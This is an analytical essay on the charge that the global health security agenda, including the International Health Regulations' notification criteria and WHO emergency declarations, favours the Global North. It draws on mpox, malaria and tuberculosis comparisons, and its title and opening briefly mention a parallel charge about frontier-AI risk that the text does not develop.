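# Northern bias in the global health security agenda, and the parallel charge against frontier-AI risk

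## What global health security is and what its critics charge

Global health security is policy aimed at preventing, detecting and containing acute health threats that can cross borders, above all outbreaks of infectious disease. Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on detecting and reporting such threats. Critics charge that this policy has a Northern bias, meaning that it serves the wealthy industrialised states (the Global North) first. They say governments put the containment of outbreaks that might reach the Global North ahead of the endemic (constantly present) diseases that kill more people in the developing states (the Global South). Critics have since made a similar charge about the attention that governments and companies give to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable current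 general-purpose AI models.

Official definitions of health security favour no country. In its annual report for 2007, WHO defined health security as activities that reduce vulnerability to acute events endangering the health of populations across regions and borders. Akhavein, Sheel and Abimbola (2025) point out in *Health security* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention speak of public health systems that can prevent, detect and respond to infectious threats wherever they occur. But WHO's definition covers only acute events, so it excludes a disease that kills at a steady rate year after year, however many people die of it.

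### Disease as a security threat

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies urgent or exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in a 1998 book, and Wenham (2019), in *The oversecuritization of global health*, explains how it applies to disease. An actor with standing, such as a government or WHO, declares that a pathogen threatens the existence of something worth protecting, which the theory calls the referent object. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor may take measures that the ordinary rules would not allow. Because securitization depends on persuasion, an issue can become a security matter whether or not the danger is real, though Wenham notes that in the case of HIV/AIDS, audiences needed to see some real risk before they would accept the claim.

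Akhavein and colleagues object that the model includes only a speaker and an audience, and leaves out the people subjected to the measures. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, those people were the residents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, whose own governments imposed coercive containment with the endorsement of some wealthy governments.

The referent object, the thing to be protected, has also changed from disease to disease. With HIV/AIDS, Wenham writes, officials worried about armies (infection rates reached 50 per cent in some African forces) and state collapse. With SARS and pandemic influenza, they worried about populations, including Western ones, and about trade and travel. The Zika emergency of 2015–16 centred on newborns with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, and uncertainty over whether the virus caused it. The upcoming Olympic Games in Brazil added to the concern.

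Because the answer varies so much, the debate keeps returning to questions that the political scientist David Baldwin asked of all security policy in 1997. Stoeva (2020), in *Dimensions of Health Security*, lists six of these questions, including by what means and at what cost security should be pursued. Most of the argument about health has centred on two others: security for whom, and security from what.

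### From cholera to the Global Health Security Agenda

States cooperated against epidemics long before anyone called it security. *International health work the beginnings* (2011) dates this cooperation to the nineteenth century, when trade and travel were growing and cholera was striking Europe in repeated waves. States held twelve sanitary conferences between 1851 and 1912. Delegates from eleven countries attended the first, in Paris, and achieved little. Britain resisted any rule that might hinder its trade, according to *Adrien Proust*, an article on a French physician who attended the later conferences. Britain and Austria argued that quarantine was useless against cholera and that the disease struck only the poor and the already sick.

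Akhavein and colleagues see the conferences as a colonial project to shield Europe from "exotic" diseases. The British position does not quite fit that reading, since Britain, the leading colonial power, wanted fewer barriers to ships from India. Today's rules still reflect both concerns. They are meant to stop disease from spreading and to protect a state with an outbreak from excessive restrictions on travel and trade.

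The language of national security came largely from Washington. Stoeva traces it through the National Security Strategies, in which US presidents set out their priorities. In the 1994 to 1996 editions, the Clinton administration treated infectious disease as a problem that slowed economic growth in poorer countries. In the 1999 edition, it stated for the first time that health problems could compromise US national security, and it emphasized contaminated food imports, new infections and HIV/AIDS. In 2000 the UN Security Council warned in Resolution 1308 that unchecked HIV/AIDS might endanger stability and security. In 2001 WHO's member states passed a resolution titled "Global health security: epidemic alert and response". Aldis (2008), in *Health security as a public health concept*, identifies this resolution as the first step in tying the phrase "global health security" to the IHR.

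In November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, a group of ministers met in Ottawa to coordinate against biological, chemical and radio-nuclear terrorism. The group became the Global Health Security Initiative, whose members are Canada, Mexico, the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission. Rushton (2011), in *Global Health Security*, one of the fullest statements of the charge of Northern bias, observes that this is close to the G8 of the time, with Mexico added and Russia left out. The ministers took up pandemic influenza in 2003. By 2009 they were describing terrorism and influenza together as their original purpose, a claim that Rushton calls "arguably slightly disingenuous".

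WHO's members adopted the present IHR in 2005, and the rules took effect in June 2007. A state uses a flow chart annexed to the rules to judge whether an outbreak might spread internationally, and must notify WHO if it might. It must also maintain certain core capacities for surveillance and response. WHO may seek information from non-governmental sources as well as from governments, and its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the rules. The revision also moved the emphasis from border controls to containing outbreaks where they begin. Aldis describes late-night drafting sessions in which one Western country pressed for a power to enter an affected country uninvited if that country's own measures looked inadequate, but most states refused.

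WHO then made "global public health security" the theme of its 2007 report. The opening pages discuss human behaviour, weather and natural disasters, but Aldis found that the report focused almost entirely on compliance with the IHR, to the exclusion of maternal deaths, child survival and nutrition. In 2014 a group of states launched the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), a partnership to build countries' capacity to deal with outbreaks. The GHSA is one part of the wider agenda and is separate from the 2001 Initiative. The West African Ebola epidemic came while the GHSA was taking shape, and Akhavein and colleagues believe it renewed the appeal of the security framing. Britain later turned Public Health England into the UK Health Security Agency, and in 2023 the US State Department created a Bureau of Global Health Security and Diplomacy.

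### The human security alternative

The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* had proposed a different idea of security. It focused on protecting people rather than territory, through development rather than arms. Security in this sense means safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, as well as protection from sudden disruptions of daily life. The report lists seven categories: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. *Human security and public health* (Roses Periago, 2012) counts pandemics among the daily threats to health in this sense, along with poor water and sanitation, neglect of mothers and children, unemployment and unsafe roads.

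In human security, the referent object, or what is to be protected, is the individual, and a threat is anything likely to do that person serious harm. The state-centred version protects the state instead, so a threat is a disease that might enter or destabilise it. A child's death from diarrhoea in a village without clean water is a failure of human security, but a government concerned with its borders would pay it little attention unless the cause might spread.

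The idea has had little effect on policy. Rushton thinks it lost ground to national security officials, who took on many of the threats it covered, and to development programmes, which took over its concern for individuals and communities. Critics whom Stoeva cites find it too broad to guide anyone. They have a point, since a list running from repression to road safety gives a health minister little help in choosing. Wenham similarly worries that campaigners have since tried to bring maternal health, salty school meals and even Brexit under the heading of health security.

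### The dispute over the term in 2007 and 2008

Developing states openly challenged the phrase "global health security" in November 2007, at a WHO meeting in Geneva on sharing influenza viruses. Indonesia had been withholding its avian influenza samples, arguing that it was unlikely to receive vaccines or other benefits in return. *WHO meeting on avian flu virus ends with draft documents* (Shashikant, 2007) describes in detail the last evening, when delegates were negotiating a one-page interim statement. In the draft, states agreed to share viruses "consistent with national laws". Portugal, speaking for the European Union, wanted to replace those words with references to international law and "global health security". Indonesia objected strongly. The EU dropped "global health security" from its proposal and then reintroduced it.

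Brazil said that it was not committed to working under the security concept. India asked why the phrase mattered so much, and Portugal replied that global health security should prevail over other laws. India accepted the need for global health security against pandemic influenza but doubted that the wording would achieve it. Thailand backed Indonesia, arguing that the statement was only a stopgap made in good will. In the end the delegates dropped the phrase and inserted "global" before "public health" in the preamble.

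A participant told Shashikant that the EU and other developed countries wanted to link virus sharing to the IHR, although WHO's legal counsel had already told the meeting that the IHR imposed no positive obligation on states to share viruses. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, had also used the phrase that week. In remarks carried in Scoop's *Improvements In Flu Surveillance Goal Of Meeting*, she said that the weaknesses of the virus-sharing system must not diminish states' obligations under the IHR, "in the interest of global health security".

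*WHO Board debates "global health security", climate, IPRs* (Tayob, 2008) reports that the argument resumed at WHO's Executive Board in January 2008. WHO's secretariat had described the IHR as an instrument for meeting the goal of international public health security. Brazil's representative answered that the IHR do not mention security, that members had never agreed on the term, and that Brazil had no idea what the goal was. The United States explained its own understanding of it. A WHO official implied that the secretariat would supply a definition, and Brazil replied that the member states should work on one themselves. Thailand objected more narrowly, saying it preferred "public health security" and wanted no link to the UN's work on peace and security.

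Third World Network circulated both of these reports. CIDRAP's *Virus-sharing pact eludes WHO group, but work will continue* describes the network as an advocate for developing countries. Aldis and Rushton both rely on these reports, so their accounts of who said what come largely from one side's observers.

### A quarrel about definitions, or about who pays

Aldis, who was on WHO's staff, argued that confusion over the term "health security" led to mistrust between industrialised and developing countries. Policymakers in industrialised countries, he wrote, use it to mean protecting their populations from outside threats such as terrorism and pandemics, while health workers and policymakers in developing countries mean something broader. To gauge the confusion, he sorted the first 100 results of an internet search for the term and found 44 that concerned only bioterrorism or cross-border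 disease, 36 on health costs and insurance in rich countries, 10 on unrelated matters such as home alarms, 7 on human security and 2 on HIV/AIDS alone. (The figures add up to 99.) He concluded that governments had to begin by agreeing on what the term meant.

Rushton thinks they already agree. He takes the same search and excludes results about home alarms and insurance, the latter because they belong to a separate and mostly American debate. That leaves 53 results, 46 of which concern bioterrorism, cross-border disease or HIV/AIDS. A tally of search results is weak evidence, but Rushton finds the same three concerns in the academic literature, in American and British national strategies and in WHO's own work on the IHR. They are fast-spreading infections, pathogens used as weapons, and HIV/AIDS epidemics severe enough to destabilise a state.

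The list does not reflect how much death and ill health each disease causes. Rushton notes that only HIV/AIDS, of WHO's top ten causes of death at the time, was widely accepted as a security issue, and hardly anyone described tobacco, road deaths or diarrhoea that way. He argues that a disease makes the list when Western governments and publics come to fear it.

The choice of threats shapes the response. Surveillance is meant to detect outbreaks, and emergency measures are meant to limit them. Both are forms of containment, which stops a disease from spreading without removing the conditions that cause it. Clean water and health education would prevent outbreaks, but governments generally treat them as separate from health security.

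Rushton disagrees with the legal scholar David Fidler about whom the new IHR protect. Fidler had welcomed them as a departure from the old state-centred order because WHO could now gather information from non-state sources. Rushton agrees that this was an advance, but he calls the result "states+", the old system with a safety net for when a government cannot or will not report. Apart from a few diseases that states must always report, the rules do not cover an outbreak that has no prospect of crossing a border or provoking travel and trade restrictions. He thinks the delegates of 1851 would have recognised the rules' purpose.

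Finally, Rushton argues that poorer states have to invest in surveillance that may not match their own health priorities, and that in an emergency others expect them to cull animals or buy expensive drugs. If wealthy states get most of the protection while poorer ones bear much of the cost, agreeing on a definition will not settle the dispute. In his view, the objectors already understand the term and dislike how the costs and benefits are divided.

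The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that the rules protect states to the claim that they protect Western states. The IHR protect Indonesia's borders as well as Germany's, so showing that they are state-centred is not enough to show that they are biased. Rushton seems aware of this, since he says only that there is a logic to the suspicion about the IHR, whatever the drafters intended. His case is stronger for the Global Health Security Initiative, whose members set out to protect themselves. HIV/AIDS also fits poorly on a list supposedly drawn from Western fears, because it was killing enormous numbers of people in Africa, even if the security case for acting on it was about armies and failing states.

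The record from Geneva mostly supports Rushton's account of the dispute. Delegates fought over the phrase because it might have set a duty to share viruses above national law, and India resisted the wording while accepting the aim. But Brazil asked for a definition written by the member states, which is close to what Aldis recommended. Aldis also warned of hidden national security agendas and argued that surveillance data are of little use to a country that cannot act on them. He counted at least four donor-supported surveillance schemes in Laos, where there was too little investment in basic health services to sustain a response. He wanted a global commitment to build up health systems as well as a common vocabulary.

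### What the charge leaves standing

Rushton says repeatedly that containment is a legitimate aim. He argues that protecting people from disease is good in itself, that Westerners have as much right to it as anyone else, and that developing countries may benefit from the system in the long run. He asks for openness about who benefits and who bears the burden, so that governments can debate priorities honestly. Akhavein and colleagues also accept that the world needs to invest in preparing for pandemics.

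*Health Security and Risk Aversion*, an article in *Bioethics*, explores three possible grounds for giving catastrophic threats special treatment: security is valuable in itself, societies need it in order to plan, and avoiding risk is sensible when decision-makers have very little information. The third applies much better to an unknown pathogen than to malaria, whose toll health ministries can roughly foresee. It is a reason to treat the two differently that is unrelated to where the victims live, but it does not settle how much to spend on each.

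The charge outlived the argument over the term. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, Mahajan, in *Casualties of Preparedness*, complained of a system preoccupied with new infections at the expense of existing ones, of uniform benchmarks that weigh most on poorer countries, and of reporting duties with no enforceable promise of vaccines or medicines in return. These are separate complaints, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. With the question of money added, there are four claims to test:

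- Selection of threats. Diseases get onto the security agenda because they alarm wealthy states, and the burden of disease counts for little. If so, official lists and emergency declarations should follow the risk to the Global North more closely than they follow deaths.
- Duties. Poorer states have to detect and report outbreaks at a cost out of proportion to what they get back, whether in outside help or in protection for their own people.
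- Money. Spending on outbreaks displaces care for endemic disease. An unequal split between the two would not be enough to show this, because the outbreak money might never have gone to endemic disease in the first place.
- Access to countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. States that supply samples and data do not get a fair share of the products, or get them too late to matter.

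## How a disease comes to count as a security threat

No treaty lists the diseases that count as threats to global health security. In a 2004 background paper for the Nuffield Trust, a British health policy charity, Harley Feldbaum and Kelley Lee found that public health specialists gave an issue the label when it met four conditions. It had to affect whole populations, cause a great deal of death or illness, do so in more than one country, and be acute, a "clear and present danger".

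Feldbaum and Lee arranged these conditions as a decision tree, which excludes childhood obesity because its harm takes decades. In their view, tuberculosis and tobacco meet all four conditions, yet foreign and security policymakers had ignored both. If so, something other than the stated conditions influenced what policymakers treated as a security threat. But tobacco also kills over decades, so the tree should exclude it for the same reason as obesity. Tuberculosis is the better example, since it spreads through the air and kills more people than any other single infectious agent. However, a tuberculosis epidemic builds slowly, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether that is acute.

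Foreign ministries were less systematic. In the same collection, Colin McInnes studied Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia and concluded that their officials took up health problems case by case, for instance when a humanitarian catastrophe loomed or a disease threatened regional stability.

Wenham writes that pathogens have looked like security threats when they spread fast, are little understood by scientists, have no known treatment, cause high rates of death or illness, or provoke a visceral fear of the suffering they cause. Ignorance and fear are not measures of harm, and both tend to fade as people get used to a disease.

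These features can favour some places over others, even though none of them refers to geography. Gross recounts in *Whose Global Health Security?* that developed countries reduced infectious disease through clean water, sanitation and vaccines, and worried about it again only in the 1980s, when new infections such as HIV appeared. The old infections that still kill on a large scale are therefore mostly in the Global South. A rule that prioritises new diseases will tend to leave out the old ones, even if its writers gave no thought to where the victims live.

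### The Annex 2 decision instrument

The closest thing to an official test of whether a disease counts as a security threat is the notification flow chart in Annex 2 of the IHR. Earlier rules required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Stevenson and Moran, in a chapter on how health security distorts the global health agenda, trace Annex 2's broader criteria to advocates who wanted early warning of serious, unexpected emergencies that might impede travel and trade.

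The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a guide for British officials, lists four diseases that a state must report in every case, without applying the flow chart's questions: smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. States must always apply the questions to cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They must also apply them to diseases of special national or regional concern and to any other event that might matter internationally, but neither list names malaria.

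The current wording is in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the World Health Assembly resolution that amended the IHR. It groups eleven questions under four criteria, and a yes to any question satisfies its criterion. A state that finds two of the four criteria satisfied must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

Suppose a poultry worker falls ill with an influenza subtype never before seen in people, while in another country malaria rises with the rains in a district where it is endemic. Health officials would probably respond roughly as follows.

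| Question | New influenza subtype, one case | Seasonal rise in malaria |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the impact serious?** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| 1. Are cases or deaths high for this place, time or population? | Arguably, since the usual number is zero | No, the rise comes every year |
| 2. Could the impact be high? | Yes, few people would be immune | Yes, young children are especially vulnerable |
| 3. Does the country need outside help? | Depends on its laboratories | Often |
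| **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** | **Yes** | **No** |
| 4. Is it unusual? | Yes, the agent is new | No, it is normal for the area and season |
| 5. Is the disease new to the country, or had it been eliminated there? | Yes | No |
| **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** | **Yes** | **Usually no** |
| 6. Is there a link to similar events abroad? | Possibly | Usually not |
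| 7. Could something carry it across a border? | Yes, travellers or birds | Sometimes, near a busy crossing |
| **Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?** | **Yes** | **No** |
| 8. Have similar events led to restrictions? | Yes, on poultry | No |
| 9. Is the suspected source an exported or imported product? | Possibly | No |
| 10. Is there an international gathering or intense tourism? | Depends on the place | Rarely |
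| 11. Have foreign officials or international media asked about it? | Almost certainly | Rarely |

The influenza case meets all four criteria, although the state would have to report it anyway because the subtype is new. The malaria meets only one, so on WHO's flow chart, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, it ends at "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information is available.

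The first question explains much of the difference. Officials compare the number of deaths with what is normal for that place and season, not with deaths from other diseases. If a district loses 500 children to malaria every rainy season, 500 deaths is the expected number, so the answer is no.

Malaria can still qualify when it departs from its usual pattern. allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the country's cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths from two to 16. Those numbers are high for Botswana and arguably unusual, which would be enough for notification. The malaria programme of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) recorded 29,938 deaths in 2025, according to Boechat's *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (2026), but a steady toll of that size need not trigger notification. The instrument is built to detect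 change, and because it can treat these two Global South countries differently, it is not simply sorting rich from poor.

The questions about travel and trade are more open to the charge of Northern bias. A yes to question 11 means that foreign officials or journalists have already taken an interest, and question 10 gives weight to places that foreign tourists visit. Many of those tourists and much of the international press come from wealthy countries. The questions are partly meant to protect affected states, which may need WHO's help in resisting unjustified restrictions, and foreign interest alone cannot make an event notifiable. Still, two equally unusual outbreaks could get different answers because only one occurred in an area popular with foreign tourists.

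Other questions have the opposite effect, so an outbreak in a poor country can pass the seriousness test more easily than the same outbreak in a rich one. The examples of a serious event include one that affects refugees or undernourished people, and a shortage of laboratories, drugs or money also counts. *Global Public Health Security*, an early explanation of the rules, acknowledges that the questions call for some judgement, and a ministry near a busy border might well report the seasonal malaria in the table.

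### Deaths and emergency declarations

After a notification, WHO's Director-General may declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), defined as an "extraordinary event" that threatens other states through international spread and may call for a coordinated response. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, for a PHEIC that is also spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Gross argues that tuberculosis, malaria and AIDS fall outside the PHEIC definition because they are not new and do not travel easily. His second reason is weak for tuberculosis and HIV, which have spread worldwide. The main obstacle is the requirement that the event be "extraordinary".

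These are some of the largest causes of death in the world:

- Tuberculosis killed 1.1 million people in 2025 and made 10.6 million ill, according to WHO figures that Wang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua. Thirty countries had 88 per cent of the new cases. Deaths have fallen by 35 per cent since 2015, though Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, notes how far progress lags behind the original target.
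- Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025). Africa had 95 per cent of the deaths, a WHO official said in allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026).
- HIV-related illnesses killed about 630,000 people in 2024, by the estimate of UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV.
- Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, killed at least 43 million people in 2021, by WHO's estimate. Almost three-quarters of them lived in low- and middle-income countries.

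By comparison, the West African Ebola epidemic killed just over 11,000 people, according to *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?*, a scientific review. The WHO had declared seven PHEICs by January 2023, all for viruses, according to the same review. It declared an eighth in August 2024, the second for mpox. It has never declared one for any of the causes of death listed above.

PHEIC declarations therefore do not track the burden of disease, but this does not show that they track danger to the Global North. Two of the eight were for Ebola, which Wenham thinks would not pose the same threat to Northern states because of their rigorous infection control. Another was for polio, by then almost entirely a problem of poorer countries. MERS, a coronavirus disease, caused an alarming outbreak in wealthy South Korea in 2015, yet WHO's advisers repeatedly declined to recommend declaring an emergency.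 Yemen's cholera epidemic points the other way, since it had reached around a million suspected cases by the end of 2017 and WHO never declared a PHEIC. Fear in the North may still explain some of the Ebola response, but these cases are too few and too mixed to establish a rule.

### Mpox before and after 2022

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, is a better test, because it was known in Africa for half a century before it spread widely in Europe and North America. Doctors first identified a human case in 1970, in what is now the DRC. By 2020 the country was reporting several thousand suspected cases a year, and WHO had not declared an emergency. In May 2022 British officials found cases with no link to travel in Africa, and more soon appeared across Europe and North America. WHO's Director-General declared a PHEIC on 23 July, when 75 countries and territories had reported about 16,000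 cases and five deaths, although nine members of his advisory committee were against it and six in favour.

Research followed a similar course, although some was already under way. American and Congolese researchers had been studying an mpox vaccine in health workers in the DRC since 2017, and in 2021 a team from Oxford began treating patients in the Central African Republic with the antiviral tecovirimat. But randomised trials of that drug in Britain, the United States and the DRC all began between August and October 2022.

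The disease itself had changed, so Northern bias may not be the whole explanation. Earlier outbreaks had usually begun with an infected animal and died out after a few human cases. In 2022 a different strain was passing between people, mainly through sex between men, in dozens of countries at once. The outbreak was unusual and was spreading internationally, so it met two of the Annex 2 criteria regardless of where the patients lived.

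The change had come years earlier, in Nigeria, which weakens this defence. During an outbreak there in 2017, the physician Dimie Ogoina and his colleagues saw many young men with genital lesions and suggested that sexual contact might be spreading the virus. Later genetic analysis indicated that it had been passing continuously between people since about 2016. Few people outside the region paid attention. But travellers from Nigeria also took mpox to four rich countries, Britain, Israel, Singapore and the United States, between 2018 and 2021, and those few cases set off no global alarm either.

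Events after 2022 complicate the charge further. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, having counted some 87,000 cases and 140 deaths worldwide. That year, the DRC alone reported 654 deaths among suspected cases, more than four times as many, though the comparison is rough because laboratories had not confirmed most of the Congolese cases. A new strain then began spreading between people in the east of the country, and by July 2024 it had reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency on 13 August. WHO made its second declaration on 14 August, which a European Union proposal on the IHR amendments cites as a reminder that stronger rules are needed. Sweden confirmed the first case of the new strain outside Africa the next day.

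WHO declared the 2024 mpox emergency after the disease had spread across African borders and before Sweden reported a case. Spread across borders explains the 2022 and 2024 declarations better than spread to wealthy countries does. It also explains why hundreds of deaths inside the DRC in 2023 brought no new declaration. The charge of Northern bias fits the history of research and early attention better. Nigerian doctors had already described the warning signs, but the large trials began only after patients filled clinics in London and New York.

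### The case for preparing for rare disasters

Defenders of the criteria can argue that last year's deaths are a poor guide to risk. A severe pandemic kills nobody in most years and tens of millions in a bad one. To compare it with a steady killer, one can calculate its expected loss, meaning the average over many years:

expected annual deaths = annual probability × deaths if it happens

Suppose a pandemic that kills 50 million people has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000,000, or 500,000 deaths a year. A milder pandemic that kills 1 million, with a 4 per cent chance each year, adds another 40,000. The total is 540,000 a year, not far below malaria's 610,000, and the severe pandemic accounts for nearly all of it. Small changes in its probability therefore change the total substantially. At 1.2 per cent, expected deaths from the severe pandemic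 alone would roughly equal those from malaria, and at 2.2 per cent they would equal those from tuberculosis.

Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers made a fuller calculation for influenza in *Pandemic risk* (2018). They used the yearly probabilities of pandemics of different severities to estimate about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Counting lost income and a monetary value for the lives lost, they put the expected cost at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Lower-middle-income countries stood to lose 1.6 per cent of their national income each year, compared with a little over 0.3 per cent for high-income countries.

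An earlier study in *The Lancet* gives similar evidence. Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006) used death records from the 1918–20 influenza pandemic to estimate that a similar virus would have killed about 62 million people in 2004, 96 per cent of them in developing countries. If that is even roughly right, people in the Global South have the most to gain from stopping such a pandemic early, whatever the motives of the governments that fund the work.

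This is a strong answer to the claim that pandemic threats matter mainly to the rich, but the probability of a severe pandemic has to be estimated from few cases, and the result depends heavily on the worst ones. WHO later estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, equal to some 20 years of the expected deaths in *Pandemic risk*. It is hard to tell from one event whether the paper's estimate was too low.

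Expected loss also gives no reason to leave tuberculosis off a list of grave threats. Tuberculosis is almost certain to kill 1.1 million people a year, more than the 720,000 expected to die from influenza. Anyone who defends leaving it off must also argue that an alarm is useful only where quick action can change the course of events. On that view, the DRC doesn't need an alarm about malaria, because people there already know about it.

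The size of a threat also does not determine where effort does the most good. Newer bed nets, vaccines and other tools helped to prevent about a million malaria deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). In the example above, a programme that cut the chance of the severe pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save an average of 50,000 lives a year. That might be excellent value, but nobody could directly observe the reduction in risk.

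In *Two Regimes of Global Health* (2010), the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff distinguishes global health security from what he calls humanitarian biomedicine. Practitioners of global health security build surveillance and emergency plans for outbreaks that have not yet happened and might reach wealthy countries. Practitioners of humanitarian biomedicine try to get treatment across borders to people already sick with diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS. The distinction helps explain why the two kinds of disease rarely compete on the same list. On this account, leaving malaria out of the security category does not amount to neglecting it, provided that the humanitarian effort has enough money and political support, which critics doubt.

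### What practitioners think the field is for

For *Four moral models of global health security* (Butcher, Kingori and Parker, 2026), Frances Butcher interviewed 38 professionals from government, charities, universities and international bodies between June 2021 and April 2022 about what they thought global health security meant. COVID-19 and Ebola were the only diseases that all of them counted as global health security issues. Nobody rejected bioweapons or laboratory accidents as part of the field, though some did not mention them.

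Interviewees disagreed about whether endemic diseases count as health security threats. An emergency specialist in East Africa compared HIV to a skirmish with a neighbour and health security to a war, or a "surprise attack". HIV was once a security issue, but Butcher and colleagues suggest that people now see it as a chronic disease because of treatment. Some interviewees included malaria because people and diseases now move through a "global village". Two said that malaria was not a health security problem but should be.

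From these answers, Butcher and colleagues drew four moral models, which they present as ways of thinking that one person may combine:

- In the threat model, the aim is to prevent large and sudden biological disasters, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Its moral basis is the number of deaths avoided.
- In the collective model, health security extends to any health problem that needs cooperation across borders, including weak health systems and some non-communicable disease. The underlying idea is that individuals should be able to protect their own health.
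- In the reframing model, practitioners accept the security system because it has the money, then try to turn it towards the needs of poorer countries. One interviewee, when asked to set up an Ebola laboratory in Sierra Leone, wanted it to test for viral hepatitis as well.
- In the humanitarian model, the priority is to relieve suffering now, whatever its cause. Its supporters might pay less attention to bird flu in American cattle than to the war in Ukraine, because the flu had not yet caused widespread human suffering.

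Most of the moral criticism is aimed at the threat model. Several interviewees complained of an "us and them mentality" that treats the Global South as the source of disease and the North as the side that needs protection. But Butcher and colleagues also found that some people from the Global South supported the threat model to varying degrees because they worried about large outbreaks. Overall, the views of people working in the South did not differ markedly from those of people working in the North. The researchers conclude that critics are wrong to treat the threat model as simple nationalism, since its supporters want to prevent mass death wherever it occurs.

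That is good evidence against the idea that only Northerners care about pandemics, but much weaker evidence about what the Global South wants, because 28 of the 38 interviewees (74 per cent) worked in high-income economies. The researchers made a further effort to recruit in the South and heard few new views, but they suspect this was because their interviewees attended the same international meetings and heard the same discussions. A district nurse in Malawi might answer differently. Individuals can also support a model for impartial reasons while their governments fund it for selfish ones.

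### Widening the category, replacing it or keeping it narrow

If the selection of threats is unfair, one remedy is to widen it, as Saha and Alleyne (2018) propose for heart disease, cancer and other non-communicable diseases in *Recognizing noncommunicable diseases as a global health security threat*. They attribute the scarce funding for these diseases partly to the failure to recognise them as a security threat, and contrast this with HIV, which attracted considerable money as a security concern. They also argue that non-communicable diseases could overwhelm health systems in low-income countries and so increase inequality and instability. They cite WHO figures showing that 42 per cent of deaths from these diseases in 2012 came before the age of 70.

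The comparison with HIV does not fully support treating non-communicable diseases as a security threat, although their scale is not in doubt. Saha and Alleyne themselves observe that fear of contagion drives the response to infections and that non-communicable diseases do not provoke it. Calling these diseases a security threat will not create that fear. Tobacco is a more promising candidate because multinational companies sell it across borders, and one of Butcher's interviewees called it a global health security threat for that reason.

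Less ambitious proposals would also widen the field. *Malaria Control, Elimination, and Prevention as Components of Health Security*, a review, points out that the IHR apply to all public health risks, so malaria programmes already fit within the existing rules. Other proposals would combine outbreak control with universal health coverage, the goal that everyone should get the care they need without financial hardship. Some advocates call this combination universal health security. The practical argument for it is sound enough, since a nurse at a clinic that treats malaria every day may be the first to notice an unfamiliar fever, but only in patients who can afford to come. Human security would go further and include anything that endangers individuals.

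Butcher and colleagues doubt that adding diseases to the list of security threats would remove the bias, because the purpose would still be containment. If governments reclassified malaria as a security threat, they might concentrate on stopping mosquitoes from reaching new areas and give less attention to bed nets for people who already live with the disease.

Holst and van de Pas (2023), in *The biomedical securitization of global health*, want to separate global health from the security approach. They object that governments look for biomedical fixes and neglect the poverty, working conditions and environmental damage that make people ill. In Germany, they write, experts and politicians took 14 months to notice how unequally COVID-19 was affecting rich and poor. Gross makes a related complaint about international law, which imposes specific duties for sudden outbreaks but covers endemic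 disease mostly through general human rights obligations and non-binding plans. He calls the habit of attending to fast-moving diseases first the "tyranny of the urgent", a phrase he takes from the legal scholars Sharifah Sekalala and John Harrington.

African governments have increasingly used another term, health sovereignty. It means that countries should set their own health priorities, pay for more of them from their own budgets and make more of their own medicines. Leaders discussed the idea at a summit in Accra in August 2025. In October 2026 Botswana set up a council to raise domestic money against malaria and neglected tropical diseases, and WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) describes a similar shift toward domestic funding in other countries.

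Sovereignty changes who decides which diseases count as security threats, so it addresses the complaint of Northern bias more directly than adding diseases to a list does. African institutions may well still use the language of threat when it fits, since Africa CDC declared mpox an emergency before WHO did. Sovereignty helps less once a virus has left the country, and a government with a very small health budget may be free to set its own priorities but unable to fund them.

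Wenham defends a narrow category for a different reason, the risk of oversecuritization. She warns that if every health problem becomes a security issue, the word "security" loses its force, and governments may fail to recognise the "big one" when it comes. She also worries about the methods. Armed forces have taken a larger part in health work, which may make communities suspicious of it, and health workers have become targets. Treating maternal health or diabetes as security issues could bring them the same problems along with the funding.

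She proposes grading health problems as global health emergencies, threats, risks or concerns, with a suitable response to each. This would be better than using one word for both Ebola and salty school meals. But someone would still have to assign the grades, and if tuberculosis were graded a mere "concern", the argument over which diseases count as security threats would resume.

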